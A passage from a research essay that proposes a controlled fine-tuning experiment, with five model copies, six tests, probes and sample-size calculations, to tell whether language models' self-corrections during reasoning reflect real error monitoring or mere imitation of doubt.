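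The best-controlled positive result they discuss also comes from fine-tuning. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to choose between options such as refrigerators or flats according to randomly chosen weights for five features. The training examples showed only the choices. When the model was asked in a separate conversation how much each feature mattered, its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights that actually guided its choices. Models without the training couldn't guess the weights (a correlation of about 0.1 or less). Further training on accurate self-reports raised the correlation to 0.74 for kinds of choice those reports had not covered.

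A reader of that one conversation couldn't have known the weights, so the model had a form of privileged access. Someone who watched it make many choices could have estimated them, as the researchers did. The model may also have retrieved a stored fact about its preferences, without observing any decision as it happened. Error monitoring needs information about a particular step in a particular trace, which a stored fact such as "I am often wrong about long products" can't provide.

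Singh and colleagues included one model trained for long reasoning, Qwen3-32B. It reproduced Lindsey's result with one of two prompts, but failed to distinguish added vectors from changed prompts when it had all three options. Without the same test on its base model, we can't tell whether the reasoning training contributed to the first result. Their Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would allow a partial comparison, because DeepSeek trained another model from the same base on R1's traces.

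## An experiment that could tell monitoring from imitation

Some research groups have varied the corrections in training data but measured mainly accuracy. Others have studied error signals without knowing which training produced them. The experiment proposed below would combine these approaches by training five copies of one base model on the same problems and giving every copy the same six tests. Several parts of it already exist as separate experiments.

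### Five copies of one model

A program should generate the problems, so that it can also check every step. This is how the pencil problem would look in each copy's training data:

| Copy | Training text |
|---|---|
| (a) Clean solutions | 17 × 20 is 340. 17 × 4 is 68. The total is 408. |
| (b) Real corrections | 17 × 20 is 340. 17 × 4 is 78. Wait, that's wrong. 17 × 4 is 68. The total is 408. |
| (c) Misplaced doubt | 17 × 20 is 340. Wait, that's wrong. 17 × 20 is 340. 17 × 4 is 78. The total is 408. |
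| (d) Corrections without doubt | 17 × 20 is 340. 17 × 4 is 78. Next, 17 × 4 is 68. The total is 408. |
| (e) Reinforcement learning | None. The model writes its own attempts and gets a reward for 408. |

Copies (b) and (c) are trained on traces with the same errors and the same number of doubts and reversals. The doubts come after the errors in (b) but are placed at random in (c). Later steps in (c) use the correct value even if no earlier step has corrected the error, so the final answers stay right.

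Each doubt in (c) should move to a step of about the same difficulty, length and position, rather than to a completely random one. Errors are more common at hard steps, so with a completely random draw, (b) could learn to doubt hard steps and would then seem better than (c) at noticing errors. With matched steps, both copies can learn which steps are hard, but only (b) can learn which are wrong.

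The text of (c) is slightly incoherent, since 340 and 78 don't add up to 408. This might lower its accuracy, but slight incoherence doesn't always do so. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained on solutions with a scrambled first tenth learned to write scrambled openings but were as accurate as models trained on clean solutions.

The errors in (b) should be ones the model makes itself, because a model trained to recognise planted errors can still miss most errors that models make on their own. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two copies each of three models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. One copy saw only correct solutions. For the other, a program planted one to four errors in a fifth of the solutions, each followed by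 "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. On Sudoku, the copy of Qwen2.5 trained with planted errors recognised 94% of new planted errors but only 8% of errors made by the copy trained on correct solutions.

The planted errors were realistic. In multiplication, the program could exactly reproduce more than 95% of the models' real errors. The models had practised on mistakes like their own, but apparently at steps where they would not have made them. For (b), researchers should therefore let copy (a) attempt the problems, cut each attempt off after its first wrong step, and add a retraction and the correct step.

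Traces with corrections are longer than clean solutions, so it is hard to match both the problems and the number of tokens. Ye and colleagues matched the tokens, and so trained their correction models on fewer problems. Adding a second, differently worded solution for some of the problems to (a) would match both. In (d), the neutral word "Next", which Kou and colleagues also used as a control, makes up some of the length. Copy (e) can share only the problems, because it generates its own training text.

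### What each comparison isolates

The main comparison is between (b) and (c), because doubt follows errors only in (b). If the model in (b) is no better than the one in (c) at telling wrong steps from right ones, it has learned nothing about errors from where the corrections were placed, as we would expect if it were only imitating.

Nobody seems to have published exactly this comparison. Ye and colleagues came close with their "fake" mistakes, but their main result was accuracy. Kang and colleagues came closest with natural traces. For each of about 6,000 problems, they collected one trace in which a wrong answer later became right and one in which every proposed answer was right. They mixed the two kinds in five proportions, from all of one kind to all of the other, and fine-tuned two models on each mixture. After a wrong answer, the next answer was right 5% to 6% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B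 and about 4% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B, with no trend across the mixtures.

This counts against learned monitoring, since practice with real corrections should have helped. But traces with only right answers may still contain corrected mistakes in the steps before the first answer, so even the models trained on 0% corrective traces may have had many examples of well-placed doubt. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) includes a different mismatch, in which a teacher model receives feedback from another step or problem. That affects the student model's guidance but not where doubt appears within a trace.

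Comparing (a) with (b) measures the total effect of training on corrections. Wu and colleagues ran this comparison and found that accuracy rose by at most about 10 points. The clean copies corrected no errors. Comparing (a) with (c) measures the effect of a doubtful style alone.

Comparing (b) with (d) isolates the effect of the words of doubt, but existing results disagree about its size. Li and colleagues found that removing reasoning keywords from traces lowered accuracy by only about 3 points, whereas *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that removing words such as "wait" and "but wait" lowered performance by a relative 49.1%. Such losses may have nothing to do with monitoring. According to *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025), a student model gives self-talk a low probability, so these words strongly influence its training, and removing them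 disturbs distillation. Lower accuracy in (d) would therefore not show that doubt helps a model notice errors.

Copy (e) tests whether rewards for right answers can produce monitoring without any examples of it. It probably won't write "wait", and reinforcement learning can remove the word from a model that already uses it. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 traces containing sentences that began with "Wait", and the model then wrote the word 7.5 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model didn't write the word once in three million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Researchers therefore need to count repeated calculations as well as words, or they will miss any monitoring in (d) and (e).

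### The six tests

**Planted errors.** Each copy continues the same partial solutions, half of which end in a wrong step. Researchers count how often the copy expresses doubt or redoes the last step within two sentences. Kou and colleagues ran this test on OLMo-3 7B. Before reinforcement learning, "wait" followed 47.1% of the errors and 19.9% of the correct steps. Afterwards, it followed 73.7% of the errors and 25.4% of the correct steps. The base model had already been trained on reasoning traces, so this is only a rough preview of (e). Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the test needs errors from a model's own attempts as well as errors planted by a program.

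The experiment should use fixed rules for the counting. *The Value Axis* (2026) uses a list of 13 phrases, including "Hold on" and "On second thought". A program can also check whether the model recalculates the same quantity. Language models are less reliable for this task. In 60 sentences that Kou and colleagues had experts label, the share of revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during reinforcement learning, but one language model's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%.

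**The model's own error or another's.** The same wrong step appears once as the model's work and once as someone else's. Tsui moved the error into the user's message, which also changes whose turn it is. A cleaner test would leave the solution in place and change only the words before it, from "My solution so far" to "A student's solution so far". If training on corrections builds a new error detector, (b) should get better at finding errors in both versions. If it connects an existing detector to the model's own writing, most of the improvement should be in the version labeled as the model's own.

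Models are also sensitive to who actually wrote the text, whatever its label. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave five chat models one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model predicted the next word with more certainty when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. A model might therefore mark another model's steps as doubtful just because they are unfamiliar, so the solutions in this test should come from a model outside the experiment.

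To test whether (b) can predict its own errors better than another model could, researchers can train a second model of the same size to predict them from (b)'s traces. If the second model does as well as (b), then (b) has no privileged access to its own errors. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) suggests a similar test.

Researchers run the same set of solutions through the base model and all five trained copies. For each model, they train a probe to distinguish wrong steps from right ones within the same problem. Because every model reads the same text, a higher AUROC after training must come from a change in the model.

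The probe should also beat a text-only baseline by a margin set in advance, such as the 0.05 that Subhnil and colleagues chose. A program that recalculated every step would score 1.0 on these problems, so no probe could beat it. A fairer baseline is an unrelated language model of the same size that gets the same text and uses about as much computation.

If the probe finds an error signal, researchers remove it from the hidden states of (b) and repeat the test with planted errors. If (b) relies on the signal, it should then doubt right and wrong steps about equally often. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* has a good control for this kind of removal. It compares the 26 features associated with self-correction with three sets of 26 random features that were active about as often and as strongly. Removing the random features did not reduce self-correction.

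**New domains.** The next test is on errors in subjects that were missing from the copies' training, such as logic puzzles or computer code. The measure is d′, calculated from the hit and false-alarm rates for expressed doubt. The test should use problems that the copies solve about equally well.

The last test keeps the text the same and changes only the model's hidden states while it reads. Berg and Kaiser (2026) provide a template in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They had models write passages about two zones with meaningless labels such as "Zone K7". They then ran the finished text through the model again, adding a vector for a pleasant or unpleasant state only during the passages about one zone. Finally, they switched the vector off and asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in. Five of the seven models favoured a zone more when its vector was pleasant. Random vectors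 had much smaller effects.

To adapt this to errors, researchers would fix the text as either "17 × 4 is 68" or "17 × 4 is 78". Just before the number, they would add a vector that makes the model expect one of the two values. They would then switch it off and measure how likely the model is to express doubt after the number. A model that compares the number on the page with the one it was about to write should produce this pattern:

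| | Text has 68 | Text has 78 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier states favour 68 | Little doubt | Much doubt |
| Earlier states favour 78 | More doubt | Less doubt |

A model that only proofreads would doubt 78 in both rows and 68 in neither. A vector that only made "wait" more likely would increase doubt in both columns. The effect should also disappear if researchers add the vector after the number. Lindsey included this control in the prefill experiment, where adding the vector after the inserted word did not make Claude accept the word.

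Earlier work gives some reason to expect this pattern. G. and Lindsey found that models represent how surprising the latest word was, given their own earlier predictions, and that changing this representation changes how certain they are about what comes next. But a surprising word is not necessarily an error, and the pattern would not prove second-order computation. As with "bread" in the prefill experiment, the added vector might just make 78 look like a fact from earlier in the text. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) calls this kind of effect "first-order leakage".

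Berg and Kaiser's results show how easily one could misread a positive finding. The vector had about the same effect when the passages described another person's visit to the zone, so the models seem to have stored something about the zone rather than about themselves.

### What the four answers predict

"Selective" in this table means that the model doubts wrong steps more often than right steps of equal difficulty.

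| Test | Imitation | Learned monitoring | Reuse | Conceptual doubt | Answers that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | (b) no more selective than (c) | (b) more selective than (c) | (b) more selective than (c) | No prediction | Learned monitoring and reuse |
| Own or another's error | More doubt about own work, right or wrong | Better detection in both | Better detection mainly in own work | No advantage on own errors | None |
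| Probe before and after | Training on (b) adds no signal | Signal grows more in (b) than in (c) | Signal already in the base model, little growth | No prediction | Imitation and reuse, on growth |
| Signal removed | Doubt unchanged | (b) no longer selective | (b) no longer selective, even if the direction comes from the base model | No prediction | Learned monitoring and reuse |
| New domains | Doubt, but not selective | Selective mainly for errors like those in training | Selective wherever the base model had a signal | No prediction | None |
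| Identical text | No effect of a mismatch | Open | Open | No effect, if the model only proofreads | Imitation and conceptual doubt |

Planting errors and removing the signal can separate imitation from the two answers that involve an error detector. The probe and the new domains are needed to tell those two apart. A strong signal in the base model would not by itself refute imitation, because the model might never use it. But if removing the signal made (b) less selective, imitation could not explain that result.

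Conceptual doubt makes few predictions because it concerns only what to call a detector. If (b) passed the test with identical text, its doubt would depend on information missing from the text, so it would be more than a proofreader. But by Singh and colleagues' standard, it would still be unclear whether the model represents its own processing.

Researchers should repeat the tests at several points during training. In *OPD-Aha* (2026), which trained a student model to reason about images, the model first became more likely to use reflective words everywhere. Later this increase faded except just before places where reflection was due. Testing only early in training would have shown imitation and missed the later behavior, which was closer to monitoring.

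### How many errors and how many training runs

Suppose (c) doubts 20% of planted errors and (b) doubts 30%. To detect this difference, each copy needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

planted errors. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The two products are the variances of a yes-or-no outcome at each rate. Detecting a difference half as large would take roughly four times as many errors.

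The test should compare the gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate in the two copies, because (b) could have a higher hit rate simply by expressing more doubt everywhere. If both copies doubt 10% of correct steps, the calculation has to include two more variances of 0.1 × 0.9, which raises the required sample to about 430 errors and 430 correct steps per copy. Each should come from a different problem, because a model tends to catch or miss errors in the same problem together.

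Errors that a model makes itself take more work to collect. If 5% of its steps are wrong, collecting 290 errors requires about 5,800 steps. The assumed rates of 20% and 30% may be too optimistic. In *Project Aletheia* (2026), only the model trained on traces with conflicts and repairs showed that behaviour, and its backtracking rate was 5%. A small pilot would show whether the assumed rates are realistic.

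These numbers cover only one training run per copy, however many errors the researchers use. Kou and colleagues warn that the uncertainty they report for publicly released models doesn't include differences between training runs. If hit rates typically varied by 5 points from one run to the next, finding a 10-point difference would take five or six runs each of (b) and (c), which would cost far more than planting a few hundred extra errors.

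### Base models that have already read reasoning traces

The design assumes a base model that hasn't learned from deliberation traces, and such models are becoming rare. Kou and colleagues found that all four Qwen3.5 base models they tested wrote "wait" 0.9 to 2 times per thousand tokens. The rate was 4.2 for SmolLM3-3B-Base and about 5 for MiMo-7B-Base, which were both pre-trained on data that included reasoning. The older Qwen2.5-32B base model never wrote "wait" in 424,454 tokens.

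The absence of "wait" from a model's output doesn't prove that the model wasn't trained on human-like deliberation traces. The base version of Qwen3-4B wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, but after one kind of reinforcement learning it wrote the word 0.29 times per thousand tokens, mostly to correct itself. Kou and colleagues suspect the habit was already latent in the base model. The Qwen model that Gandhi and colleagues studied also backtracked before they trained it.

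Contamination can't create a difference between (b) and (c), because all five copies start from the same base model, but it can hide one if (c) still expresses doubt in the right places because of earlier training. It is a bigger problem when comparing learned monitoring with reuse. If the base model has an error signal but was also trained on thousands of traces, the signal may come from those traces or from ordinary text, and the probe can't distinguish the two sources.

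Researchers could get around this with OLMo-3, because its developers released every training stage. Before mid-training, the 7-billion-parameter model hardly wrote "wait", but it also solved only 0.1% of a standard set of maths problems. Mid-training raised its accuracy to 35.7% and also introduced the word. Researchers could repeat mid-training with the reasoning traces filtered out, which would give them a capable model whose training data they knew. This would be expensive, but it is the cleanest starting point for the experiment.

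### Accuracy, scattered signals and model size

Better arithmetic alone can look like better monitoring, and Kou and colleagues' results may be an example. During reinforcement learning from the OLMo-3 base model, accuracy rose from about 52% to 85%, and d′ for all expressions of doubt rose from 0.57 to 1.09. When reinforcement learning began from models that were already about 90% accurate, accuracy rose by less than 2 points, while d′ rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in the smaller model and fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in the larger.

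Researchers can control for this by asking each copy to work out every planted step without the trace, then comparing the copies only on steps that all of them nearly always get right. If (b) notices more errors than (c) on these steps, better arithmetic can't be the reason.

An error signal may also be spread over many directions in the hidden states, so researchers should remove it in rounds, training a new probe each time until no probe can detect it. If the model's arithmetic fails while a probe can still detect the signal, the test is inconclusive.

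Small models make many training runs affordable, but they may lack the abilities being tested. G. and Lindsey found that models of about 2 billion parameters were no more certain when reading their own text than when reading other models' text. The difference grew steadily with size in models of up to about 70 billion parameters. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) reports that models with 1.5 billion parameters gained little from learning to critique their own reasoning. Wu and colleagues' models were no larger, so their poor results with real errors may not hold for large models.

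Berg and Kaiser's effect depends on the kind of training as well as model size. In a 32-billion-parameter model, it was nearly absent from the base version and still small after fine-tuning on examples. It emerged mainly when the model was trained on people's or other models' preferences between answers. Copies (a) to (d) get no preference training, so their failing the identical-text test would be weak evidence about finished chat models. Researchers could run all five copies several times at around 7 billion parameters, then repeat (b) and (c) once or twice at 32 billion, giving both the same preference training before the last test.
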